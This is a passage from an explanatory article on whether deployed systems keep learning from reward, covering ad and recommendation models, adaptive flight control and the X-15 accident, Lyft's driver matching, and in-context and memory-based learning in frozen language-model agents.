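p(1 hour) = p(30 days) × F(1 hour)

where p is the probability of a conversion within the given time and F is the share of the 30-day conversions that arrive within the first hour. Suppose 2% of clicks lead to a purchase within 30 days, half of them in the first hour. The one-hour labels then show a rate of 1%. They would also show 1% if only 1% of clicks ever led to a purchase and all of those buyers bought at once. The labels can't distinguish the two cases, so the system has to learn F from something else.

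TWICE learns F from purchases as they arrive, but it can't simply count delays. For example, suppose a campaign got 100 clicks a week ago and 1,000 today, and 10% of clicks convert, half of them on the same day and half a week later. Today's purchases are then 50 from today's clicks and 5 from last week's. Counting these purchases by delay would put the same-day share at 91% instead of 50%, because the campaign has grown. TWICE corrects for this by weighting each possible delay by the number of conversions the model had predicted for clicks of that age. In the example, 50 out of an expected 100 and 5 out of an expected 10 both give the correct share of one half.

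Kwai's system updates its model every hour, and preparing the data and training the model take 29 minutes. In an eight-day test on 10% of traffic, TWICE raised revenue by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1% compared with the existing model, which already used an older correction for delay. Kwai then adopted it for all traffic. Li, Sha and colleagues could compute the results only after the 30-day window had closed for every user, more than a month after the test began.

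### The click predictor

Systems that learn from clicks use them in quite different ways, although people often call all of these systems reinforcement learning. The simplest design combines a predictor with a fixed ranking rule.

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system behind Google's search ads. When someone searches, Google finds ads whose keywords match the query. An auction then determines which ads to show, in what order and at what price. Its main inputs are the advertisers' bids and each ad's predicted probability of a click. In a simple auction that multiplies the two, a $2 bid with a 3% chance of a click (6 cents) beats a $1 bid with a 5% chance (5 cents).

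The predictor is a logistic regression, a model that adds up one weight for each feature present and converts the sum into a probability p. It has billions of weights, but typically only hundreds of features are present for any one ad. After each impression, the slope of the prediction error for each of those features is

g = (p − y) × x

where y is the label and x is the feature's value, usually 1. The algorithm moves the weight in the opposite direction. If p is 0.05, a click gives g = −0.95 and a missing click gives g = +0.05. Over 100 impressions with 5 clicks, the upward pushes total 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 and the downward pushes total 95 × 0.05 = 4.75. They cancel out, because the prediction is already correct.

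Google's algorithm, FTRL-Proximal, adds to this basic update by keeping each weight at exactly zero until enough evidence has accumulated, which makes the model small enough to copy to many data centres. A cruder method, which ignored each feature until it had appeared a set number of times, needed about three times as many non-zero weights for the same accuracy.

The algorithm also gives each weight its own step size, α / (β + √Σg²), where Σg² is the sum of the squares of that feature's past slopes, α sets the overall scale and β is usually 1. With a 5% click rate, a feature with 100 past impressions takes steps about 69 times as large as one with a million. The model therefore learns quickly about new ads and hardly changes its weights for long-established ones. Compared with using a single step size for all weights, this cut the model's ranking error (1 minus AUC) by 11.2%. McMahan and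 colleagues considered 1% a large improvement in this setting.

In the strict sense, this system learns online without receiving a reward. The click is a reward only by a loose definition, because it changes how the system behaves. An algorithm that learns from reward adjusts its behaviour to get more of it, whereas this one adjusts only to predict clicks accurately, and it learns as much from a fall in clicks as from a rise. A policy gradient keeps moving towards the better headline until that headline gets almost every view, but the predictor stops changing once its estimates are right. The preference for ads that people click comes from the auction rule, which Google's engineers wrote and can change without retraining the predictor. McMahan and colleagues value this separation.

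The predictor still influences its own training data, because it gets data only on ads that win the auction. If its estimate for an ad is too low, the ad may never get the impressions needed to correct that estimate.

### The contextual bandit

A *bandit* algorithm deals with that problem by making exploration part of how it chooses. It is named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because it resembles a gambler who has to find the best of several machines by playing them. The headline chooser that gave 5% of views to its less favoured option was a simple bandit. A *contextual* bandit also takes the situation into account, so it could learn that B works better in the evening.

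Most bandits explore more selectively than that chooser. *Upper confidence bound* methods add a margin for uncertainty to each option's estimate and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose headline A has a 5% click rate over 10,000 views and B has 4% over 100 views. With a margin of two standard errors, A scores 5.4% and B scores 7.9%, so the site shows B. If B's rate is still 4% after 2,000 views, its score falls to 4.9% and the site goes back to A. *Thompson sampling* instead draws a random plausible click rate for each option and shows the option with the highest draw, so it occasionally shows options whose rates are still uncertain.

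A click is a reward in the strict sense here, because the algorithm chooses what to show in order to collect as many clicks as possible over time. In practice, such an algorithm can differ only slightly from a click predictor. McMahan and colleagues devised a score for the uncertainty of each prediction that takes little compute, and noted that it could help balance trying unfamiliar ads against showing proven ones. Adding a bonus for uncertainty to the ad auction would turn their predictor into a contextual bandit.

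*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) reports that bandits have worked well in news recommendation and display advertising. But a standard bandit treats each impression as a separate event, so it records a success when a misleading thumbnail gets a click, even if the user then closes the app.

### The policy trained for long-term reward

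Chen and colleagues wanted YouTube's recommendations to take later behaviour into account. For each recommended video, they added up the rewards from the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours. Videos that the user didn't click got a reward of zero. They then used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, to train the policy to choose among millions of videos.

YouTube's recommender uses reinforcement learning in the strict sense, but its policy can't learn from each outcome as it happens. YouTube collected logs every several hours and updated the parameters many times before deploying a new version. The logs also included videos that other recommenders had chosen, so the data was off-policy, and Chen and colleagues corrected for this with importance weights. These weights depend on how likely the old policies were to choose each video. Chen and colleagues didn't know those probabilities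 because they didn't control all the recommenders, so they trained a second output of the network to estimate them.

A simulation with ten items shows why the correction matters. The items earn rewards of 1 to 10, matching their numbers. The old policy mostly shows the worst items and earns 4 on average. Without the correction, the new policy learns to show each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old policy showed it. It favours the middle items, shows item 10 only 4.5% of the time, and earns 5.5 on average. With the correction, it learns to show item 10 every time.

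YouTube shows many videos at once, so a policy that puts all its probability on a single best video isn't ideal. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the video's current probability and K is the number of videos to choose. With K = 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video that the policy almost never picks, 0.56 for one with a probability of 20%, and nearly zero for one at 50%. Once a good video is likely enough to appear on the page, the updates stop raising its probability, so other videos can become more likely too.

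The policy also had to explore, but showing videos at random would have led to inappropriate recommendations. YouTube therefore kept the most probable videos and drew the rest at random from other high-scoring ones. To measure the benefit of exploring, Chen and colleagues trained one model partly on data from the 5% of users who received these partly random recommendations, and compared it with a model trained on the same amount of data from ordinary recommendations.

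| Change tested on live users | Time spent watching | Number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on exploration data | +0.07% | Not given |
| Off-policy correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjustment for showing K videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

These gains can't be added together because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, each successful change became part of the baseline for the next test. Chen and colleagues also interpreted the measures somewhat generously. Watch time and the number of videos viewed are both proxies for satisfaction. They took a 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more, but then counted the next change as an improvement even though videos viewed fell while watch time rose.

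Limiting the importance weights mattered almost as much as the corrections themselves. YouTube capped the weights at about 20, and when Chen and colleagues raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. With the higher cap, a few logged videos that happened to do well could dominate training.

New events entered the training data within 24 hours. A reward that covers 4 to 10 hours of behaviour isn't complete until those hours have passed, so a policy with a long-term reward learns more slowly than a click predictor that updates every few minutes. The policy was one of many programs that nominated videos, and a separate model ranked the nominations before users saw them.

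Training on logs is still the practice for this design. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction in Chen and colleagues' method to several consecutive actions. Its agent also learns only from records that an earlier policy produced.

### A frozen writer for Facebook ads

An advertising model can also learn from reward only before release. Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests new wordings for their ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter language model, for this tool in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

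Advertisers had long tested several texts for the same ad, keeping the picture and the audience unchanged. Jiang and colleagues paired texts from these tests and labeled the one with the higher click rate as better. They used the pairs to train a *reward model*, a second network that scores any ad text. AdLlama then wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and a policy gradient algorithm made AdLlama more likely to write high-scoring text. The training objective also penalized drifting too far from the original model, and it penalized length because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

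AdLlama's reward came from a reward model that estimated how well its ads would do, based on the results of older ads. No Facebook user had clicked or ignored the ads being scored. Jiang and colleagues measured success by clicks rather than purchases, which advertisers ultimately want, because purchases are rarer and give a much noisier signal.

AdLlama was frozen in use, so clicks on its ads did not change how it wrote later ones. Jiang and colleagues describe its training as a single round of offline reinforcement learning, with no real-time interaction. Clicks could still affect which ads people saw, because an advertiser could select up to five versions of a text and Meta's delivery system favoured those that performed best.

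Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on about 35,000 American advertisers. Those given AdLlama had a click rate 6.7% higher than those given a model trained to imitate good ads, or about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a range of about 0.7% to 13% for the increase. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, so they seem to have liked its suggestions.

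Jiang and colleagues propose training later versions of the model on the results of its own ads. Doing this at intervals would be periodic retraining, and it could help the model pick up new trends and try styles that the old ads didn't contain. The 6.7% gain came from a single round of training on past clicks, so it doesn't measure how much further rounds would add.

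## Do control and dispatch systems keep learning after installation?

Some control and dispatch systems keep learning after installation, but the amount of feedback they get doesn't explain which ones do. A controller attached to a machine can measure the results of its actions thousands of times a second, far more often than an advertiser sees clicks. Yet the best-known controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, stopped learning before they were connected to real machines. Simpler controllers have adjusted themselves during operation since the 1950s, and in 2021 Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders began learning from live trips.

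A control system can react to measurements without learning from them. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19°C reacts to the temperature, but its rule stays the same. It would be learning if it started switching the heating off earlier because the room kept overheating. A frozen policy can likewise react to changing conditions, as long as its training covered those changes.

### Trained in simulation, then fixed

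A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, inside a ring-shaped vessel. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a policy to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The reward depended on how closely the plasma matched a target position, current and shape. Training typically took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of a simulator running in parallel.

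Training used a policy network that chose the voltages and a larger "critic" network that estimated future reward. Only the policy ran on the tokamak. During training it explored by choosing partly random voltages, but the installed version always used the average of the voltages it might have chosen. The installed version also received no reward, and its weights did not change.

A fixed policy was good enough partly because it controlled the plasma for about a second at most, which left little time for conditions to drift. The simulator also reproduced the delays and noise of the real equipment. Degrave and colleagues varied properties such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance between simulated runs without giving the policy their values, so it had to learn to cope with the whole range. They also ended a run with a large penalty whenever the plasma entered conditions that the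 simulator represented poorly. The policy therefore learned to avoid those conditions and was less likely to meet them on the real machine.

In the first full test, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma's current and 0.75 cm in its shape, well within the goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. Some other quantities stayed slightly off target throughout an experiment. Degrave and colleagues suggest fixing this by giving the policy a memory, which would not require learning in service. They also considered further training on data from the tokamak, but there would be little or no such data for a new plasma shape. To produce a new shape, they adjusted the reward and trained another policy, so the weights changed only between experiments.

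Loon's stratospheric balloons flew for much longer. They tried to stay near a chosen location by rising or sinking into winds that blew in different directions. Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* says the algorithm learned by experimenting in simulation before Loon used it across the fleet. Cosmos' *AI makes its mark in the stratosphere* reports that in a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, balloons with this controller returned to position faster than conventionally controlled ones and used about as much battery power.

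Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed policies like these two worked because the environment was stable or easy to simulate, or because the deployment was brief or localised. Brevity explains the tokamak's success better than that of the balloons, which stayed up for weeks. The balloon policy was trained on wind data with random noise added, which exposed it to a wider range of winds than the original data contained, and it kept reacting to the winds it met. Its designers, quoted in Cosmos, credit this flexibility for its continued good performance. However, 39 days is too short to show how well a fixed policy handles slower changes, such as ageing equipment or an unusual year.

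### Controllers that adjust themselves

Adaptive control changes a controller's parameters while it operates. Aircraft provided the original motive, because a setting that works in thick air at low altitude may work badly in thin air. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the field's central idea to a 1958 method known as the MIT rule:

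dθ/dt = −k × e × ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is the adjustable parameter, e is the difference between the machine's actual behavior and the behavior specified by a reference model, and k sets the speed of adjustment. The term ∂e/∂θ is how much the error changes when θ changes. Since e × ∂e/∂θ is the slope of half the squared error, the rule moves θ in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose a pilot requests a pitch rate of 1. The controller multiplies the request by θ, and the aircraft's pitch rate is the result times the effectiveness of its control surfaces. At low altitude the effectiveness is 1, so θ = 1 produces the requested rate. Higher up, the effectiveness falls to 0.5 and the aircraft delivers only 0.5, an error of −0.5. The controller can correct this without measuring the effectiveness, as long as raising θ raises the response. At each step, it changes θ by −k times the error times the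 pilot's request. With k = 0.4, θ rises to 1.2 and the error shrinks to −0.4. After the next step, θ is 1.36 and the error is −0.32, and θ gradually approaches 2, which restores the requested rate.

The error's sign shows which way to move θ, whereas a reward of 0.6 doesn't show what would have earned 0.7. An adaptive controller can therefore adjust without trying random alternatives, but it needs a reference for the correct response, which a headline chooser doesn't have.

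#### Why the inputs must vary

If the pilot in the example requests nothing, the correction is zero and θ does not change, even if it is wrong. A second problem arises when a controller has several parameters. Suppose it is estimating how strongly the elevator and the throttle each affect the climb rate, and the pilot always moves them together. If moving both by one unit adds 3 to the climb rate, effects of 1 and 2 fit the data as well as effects of 2 and 1. The controller works well until the pilot moves the elevator or the throttle alone.

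Engineers call inputs *persistently exciting* if they vary enough to reveal the true parameters. A controller may have to disturb the machine on purpose to get such inputs, which conflicts with keeping it steady. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit Alexander Feldbaum with describing this conflict in 1960 as *dual control*, and identify it with the trade-off between exploring and using what has already worked. An adaptive controller can still track its target without persistently exciting inputs, but it may not have learned the right parameters, so a small tracking error is poor evidence that it is ready for new conditions.

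#### How the adjustment becomes unstable

Engineers soon found that the MIT rule could make a machine unstable, especially when adjustments lagged behind the error. In the same pitch example, a controller with a larger k of 2.4 corrects almost all of the error in one step if it acts on the latest measurement. If it uses the measurement from one step earlier, it keeps correcting an error it has already removed.

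| Step | Error with immediate corrections | Error with corrections one step late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −0.96 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 1.28 |

With the smaller k of 0.4, the same delay is harmless, but the controller adapts more slowly. Large inputs can also make the error grow, even without a delay. If the pilot requests a pitch rate of 4 rather than 1, each correction has 16 times the effect on the error. Even with k = 0.4, each error is then 2.2 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction. Many designs therefore scale the step down when the signals are large.

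From the 1960s, researchers replaced the simple downhill rule with rules based on *Lyapunov functions*. Such a function combines the errors into one number, and the designer chooses an update that never increases that number. The resulting guarantees assume that only certain parameters are unknown. By the early 1980s, researchers knew that disturbances and unmodelled behaviour could still make these controllers fail. A gust of wind, for instance, causes an error that no value of θ would have prevented, but the controller changes θ anyway. Later designs modified the update or used more varied commands.

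### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968. Only one of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive control system, the MH-96. It adjusted the *gain*, which determines how far the control surfaces move in response to a given error. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 raised the gain until it detected signs of oscillation and then reduced it, which kept the gain as high as the aircraft could tolerate. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two, particularly during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

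A controller that always runs near the edge of stability has little margin if something fails. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System*, engineers struggled during development with structural resonance and with limits on how fast the actuators could move the control surfaces.

On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, conclude that electrical arcing in a wingtip experiment started the accident. Management had not required environmental tests of such equipment. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. During that time, Adams reported malfunction lights, and ground control repeatedly told him he was on course. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at five times the speed of sound.

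According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, the aircraft came out of the spin at 118,000 feet in an upside-down dive, and Adams had a good chance of levelling out and landing. The MH-96 then went into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation, which prevented its gain changer from reducing the pitching as the air pressure on the aircraft rose. The pitching grew more violent, and the aircraft broke up near 65,000 feet. Barshi and colleagues place the breakup 17 seconds after the limit cycle began.

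NASA's accounts differ on how much the control system was to blame. The biography states that the MH-96 "caused the airplane to break up during reentry". NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says only that it contributed to the accident. Barshi and colleagues say that loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but they classify the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor, and the untested equipment and the failure to warn Adams as the causes. They also think he could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to.

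These accounts support the claim that the adaptive system broke up an aircraft that other failures had already endangered, but not that it caused the whole accident. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew. How reassuring that is depends on how many such vehicles have flown.

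Dydek and colleagues claim that a modern adaptive controller would have completed all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely. They tested one in a simulation that represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and the controller recovered. But they had no recorded flight data from the accident, and their simulation of the original controller did not reproduce the recovery from the spin. The result therefore shows only that better update rules can handle one plausible fault. NASA later planned an adaptive control system, based partly on the X-15's, for its Space Launch System rocket.

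### Matching drivers and riders at Lyft

Lyft can tolerate a bad decision more easily than a pilot can, since the usual result is a longer wait. Every few seconds, it scores each possible pairing of waiting riders and available drivers, then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total. Engineers used to set those scores, for example to favour short pickups. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft instead began to score each trip by its effect on the driver's future earnings.

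The system estimates V(s), the amount a driver can expect to earn over the following hours from place and time s. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am, and one goes on to earn $300 and the other $150. The value of being in Oakland at that time is the average, $225. Leaving out the chance of cancellation, the score of a trip is

r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the fare, s′ is the place and time at which the trip ends, d is its duration and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later earnings count for less. Suppose a driver in Oakland could take a $20 trip to an area worth $215 or a $15 trip to an area worth $230. Ignoring γ, the first scores 20 + 215 − 225 = 10 and the second scores 15 + 230 − 225 = 20. The system prefers the cheaper trip because it leaves the driver in a better place.

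The same expression updates the estimate once the system has matched a driver:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s) ]

With a step size α of 0.1, the $15 trip raises Oakland's value from $225 to $227. The system treats a waiting driver as taking a four-second trip with no fare, so an area's value falls slightly while drivers sit idle there. This method, called *temporal-difference learning*, lets Lyft's system learn immediately because it uses V(s′) to estimate the driver's earnings for the rest of the day, whereas YouTube's policy had to wait 4 to 10 hours for its complete reward. However, an error in one area's value can spread to the areas from which drivers travel there.

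Many combinations of place and time have few trips, so Lyft builds each value from shared components for map squares, times of day and vehicle types. A trip from one square also informs the estimates for neighbouring squares. Lyft chose this simple formula over a neural network because it wanted such an important system to be easier to understand.

Earlier ride-hailing systems kept such values fixed for about a week at a time, while Lyft's system updates them continuously in service. In Miami, Lyft's values rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and fell again several days later. Engineers still make other changes between releases. An early version overlooked some complications of the real marketplace and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases. Further learning could not be relied on to fix this.

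#### Testing by switching the whole city

Lyft tested the new algorithm with *switchback experiments*, which alternate between two policies for everyone in a region. An ordinary A/B test would have understated the benefit, because if the algorithm moved more drivers towards the airport for one group of riders, the other group would also find a car there more easily.

In a simplified version with one-hour blocks, a random draw assigns the first hour to the old or the new algorithm, and the second hour gets the other one. The next pair of hours gets another draw. A second week reverses every assignment, so each algorithm runs once in every hour of the week. Lyft discarded data around each switch, when the effects of both algorithms overlapped.

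One-hour blocks would have been too short because the new algorithm can only move drivers by giving them trips, and most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. Lyft therefore needed blocks of more than four hours, which gives a region fewer than 42 blocks a week instead of 168. Each test of a new version takes longer as a result, even though the algorithm learns in real time.

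During the experiments, the number of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate that the extra rides were worth more than $30 million a year in revenue, and most of the people who reported this estimate worked at Lyft. The company introduced the algorithm in all its markets in late 2021.

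The experiment also changed two things at once. The old algorithm did not consider a driver's future earnings, while the new one considered them and updated its estimates in real time. Behdin and colleagues present the gain as evidence for continual learning, but some or even most of it could have come from considering future earnings. Separating the two effects would require comparing the new algorithm with a version that updates the same value estimates only once a week.

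### Cooling plants and robots

Commercial cooling falls between these cases. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind and Google with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. Energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* identifies the sites as a university's chiller plant and a mixed-use commercial building.

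The agent recommended setpoints, such as target temperatures, to the existing controllers. It first ruled out actions that it predicted would break a comfort or safety limit, then usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. If none remained, it returned control to the building's ordinary operating sequence. This protected the building from some of the agent's mistakes, but the check depended on the agent's own predictions.

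The agent also explored occasionally, when it was uncertain about the results of an action. Exploration is worthwhile only if the model is later trained on the data it produces, so the design suggests retraining on data from the plant. It doesn't require updating the parameters after every action, which is what Lyft does. The results come from two field experiments, so they are weak evidence about how the agent would perform over several years of routine use.

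The case for continual learning is strong in robotics because joints wear and sensors degrade. Behdin and colleagues note that even an industrial arm repeating one task gradually becomes less accurate. In their test with a pendulum whose joint slowly rusted, a fixed policy eventually failed, while one that kept learning maintained its performance. But their two examples of continual learning in commercial use, Cursor Tab and Lyft, are not robots.

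Most methods for moving a policy from simulation to a physical robot try to prepare it fully before deployment, much as Degrave and colleagues did for the tokamak. Training on physical robots now requires fewer attempts. Behdin and colleagues cite a grasping system that needed 5,000 real-world attempts instead of 580,000, but those attempts still took place before release. After release, the reward may disappear. Instruments can score a robot vacuum cleaner throughout a factory test, but in a home it gets only sporadic feedback, which a worn sensor may make wrong.

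## Can an agent with fixed weights still learn from reward?

An agent with fixed weights can improve from feedback, because its behaviour depends on its context as well as its weights. The *context* is the text a language model is given as input: its instructions, the conversation so far and anything retrieved from memory. If a program adds the result of yesterday's attempt to that text, the same model may act differently today. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from the reward and how much from seeing more examples.

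In policy gradient notation, the policy becomes π(a|s,C,θ), where C is the context. Retraining changes the weights θ, while a frozen agent can change only C. There are four common ways to change C.

| Mechanism | What feedback changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback within one context | The current prompt | Until the session ends or the text no longer fits |
| Memory kept across sessions | Notes in an external store | Until someone edits or deletes the note |
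| Library of skills or tools | Stored procedures or programs | Until a new version replaces the old one |
| Small learned chooser | The parameters of a separate, much smaller policy, which selects instructions for the model | Until later feedback revises them |

### One cycle, from a score to a different action

*Learning on the Job* tested the second mechanism on simulated bank customers. One cycle works as follows.

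1. The agent handles a customer's request. It searches about 700 documents for the bank's rules and makes changes in a database.
2. A program compares the final database with the correct one and returns a single bit, success or failure.
3. The agent rereads the conversation with this verdict and stores one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". After a failure it may record only what to avoid, since it doesn't know what would have worked.
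4. In a later conversation, the agent searches the store with a description of the new request.
5. If it finds a relevant rule, the rule enters its context, and the agent may choose a different action.

The agent, a frozen Mistral Large model, attempted each of 97 tasks four times. It succeeded in 6.4% of conversations without memory, 10.3% with memory and the one-bit verdict, and 17.0% when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. All three versions did about equally well in the first round, when the memory stores were empty, so the difference came from what the agent had stored.

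Only the verdict is a reward, because the correct sequence tells the agent what it should have done. Of the 84 tasks that the agent never solved without memory, seeing the correct sequences helped it solve 22, while verdicts alone helped it solve only 5. A verdict can't give the agent a solution it hasn't found, but it can help the agent repeat one that worked. When the agent that learned from verdicts solved a task, it solved that task again in the next round 88% of the time.

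Because the tasks repeated, the store might have held answers to particular tasks rather than general lessons. *Learning on the Job* argues otherwise because the simulated customers behaved differently each time, and because a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, improved from 24.8% to 31.4% by reading Mistral's store. The second argument is weak, since Sonnet faced the same 97 tasks and stored answers would have helped it too. The study has three other limitations: the verdicts were always correct, each version ran only once, and the company that makes the memory system conducted the study.

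### Does a number in the prompt work as a reward?

*In-context reinforcement learning* puts past attempts and their rewards into the prompt. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tried it on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, one answer is (7 − 8/8) × 4. GPT-4.1 proposed a solution, and a second copy of GPT-4.1 rated each step from 0 to 3 for its chance of leading to 24. The next prompt contained all earlier attempts with their ratings, plus an instruction that alternated between trying something different and building on the best attempts.

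After 50 rounds, the model had found a correct answer to 90% of the problems, compared with 6% in a single attempt. Some of this gain comes simply from having more chances to succeed. To measure that part, Song and colleagues had the model make independent attempts and used a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer. This solved 49% of the problems, so retrying accounts for about half of the gain.

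Other controls tested whether the ratings mattered. The model did worse when every rating was set to zero, when the prompt held only the last three attempts, and when the prompt asked for a different answer each time without showing any ratings. In another test, the model had to reconstruct the abstracts of papers published after its training ended, and its only information about the real text was a numerical score. It kept improving over 200 rounds, while more independent attempts soon stopped improving the results.

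Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, ruled out retries as an explanation more directly by testing models on questions they hadn't attempted. In one task, a model had to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories and was told after each guess only whether it was right. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on separate test questions rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. Almost all of the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the rewards or swapped the feedback for right and wrong guesses.

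However, the best results came from prompts that included only the model's correct guesses. When the prompt contained every past guess, each marked right or wrong, the model did not learn effectively. The reward was therefore most useful as a filter, which a simple program applied before the guesses went into the prompt. Exploration still mattered, because the model had to produce the correct guesses itself.

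*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that models learn from the reward values in their prompts. The researchers gave models earlier attempts at programming problems and simulated science experiments, then reversed, randomised or deleted the rewards. The models still did better than with no history, and improved by nearly as much as with the true rewards. In a stricter test with six models, the attempts in the prompt were identical and only the rewards differed. In 213 of 360 combinations of model and problem, earlier attempts with true rewards brought no improvement over no history. In the other 147, true rewards beat both reversed and random ones only 14 times. That count is somewhat harsh, because it treats a tie as evidence against learning from rewards, even if every version did equally well.

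A further experiment suggests that the models were mostly imitating earlier attempts. One model's new programs matched an earlier attempt 16.3% of the time when the prompt left those attempts out, and 34.3% when it included them. Including a failed attempt made the model more likely to repeat it, even when the prompt also gave its low score. Telling the model to try a different direction barely helped. The order of the attempts mattered much more than their scores. Moving the best one to the end of the prompt raised its chance of being copied from 3.0% to 13.2%.

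These results fit well with those of Monea and colleagues. If a model copies what it sees, filtering out failures should help more than labelling them. The results are harder to reconcile with those of Song and colleagues, who found that removing the rewards made performance worse. Song and colleagues used larger models for their main tests and gave a rating for each step of the Game of 24. Kwon and colleagues tested no very large models and showed the model at most ten attempts at a time. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

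### Notes and skills that outlast a session

Most memory systems store written lessons, but Kwon and colleagues studied raw attempts. When they replaced the attempts with a summary of what had gone wrong, the model stopped copying its failures, although that doesn't guarantee better answers. *ReasoningBank* (2025) stores strategies drawn from successes and failures, and reports consistent improvements with less repeated exploration.

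Memory does not always help. In *From Language to Action* (2026), language models that planned a robot's actions were given records of up to three earlier runs. The models made fewer unnecessary tool calls on average, but the effect on task success was inconclusive and varied between models and tasks.

A skill library stores procedures for the agent to reuse. In *Memento-Skills*, the agent retrieves a skill, uses it, and rewrites it based on the result. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) stores experience as executable code, partly because a large collection of free-text notes can become outdated, repetitive or contradictory and is hard to check. Engineers can run tests on code before the agent reuses it, which they can't do with written advice.

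### A small learner around a frozen model

The fourth mechanism applies ordinary reinforcement learning to a policy small enough to update after every interaction. In *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a policy, called FABLE. It is a contextual bandit that chooses how a frozen agent should treat a particular user, without access to the agent's weights.

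In the main experiment, FABLE made three choices for each task: whether the agent should use the whole conversation or only the latest message; whether it should work as usual, verify information or ask for missing details; and whether its answer should be direct, concise or guided. This gave 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, and FABLE turned each into an instruction at the end of the prompt. It first removed any combination that the system's permissions ruled out, then used Thompson sampling to choose among the rest. Giving forbidden combinations a large penalty instead would have been less safe, because an optimistic random draw could outweigh the penalty.

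The user gives one score for the whole interaction, so FABLE has to work out which choice deserves the credit. It predicts

score = default score − cost + φ·θ

where the default score and the cost are fixed in advance, φ lists the choices made, and θ holds this user's preferences, which FABLE learns. Suppose it uses the whole conversation, verifies information and gives a guided answer, and the score is 0.6 lower than predicted. It can't tell which choice was at fault, so it lowers its estimate for each by 0.15. Next time it keeps the first two choices but gives a concise answer, and the score matches the default prediction. The estimates become −0.1 for each of the first two, −0.2 for guided answers and +0.1 for concise ones, so the guided answer now gets twice as much blame as either of the other two choices. (This example assumes equal uncertainty about every choice and about the score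 itself, and it omits interactions between choices, which FABLE also models.)

Jin and colleagues tested FABLE on simulated customer service with two types of user, one who preferred concise answers and one who preferred guided explanations. They had FABLE learn on some tasks, then evaluated it on others.

| Measure | Agent alone | FABLE without updates | FABLE with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the preferred answer length (0 to 1) | 0.435 | 0.693 | 0.717 |
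| Combined reward (0 to 1) | 0.563 | 0.635 | 0.640 |
| Tasks completed | 60.8% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came before any learning, because FABLE started with information about each user's preferences. Updating from feedback added only 0.024 to the match, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.045. Without the initial information, FABLE reached a match of only 0.553 after learning. The difference in completed tasks could easily be due to chance. FABLE therefore supports asking users what they want more than learning it from their scores, at least over so few interactions.

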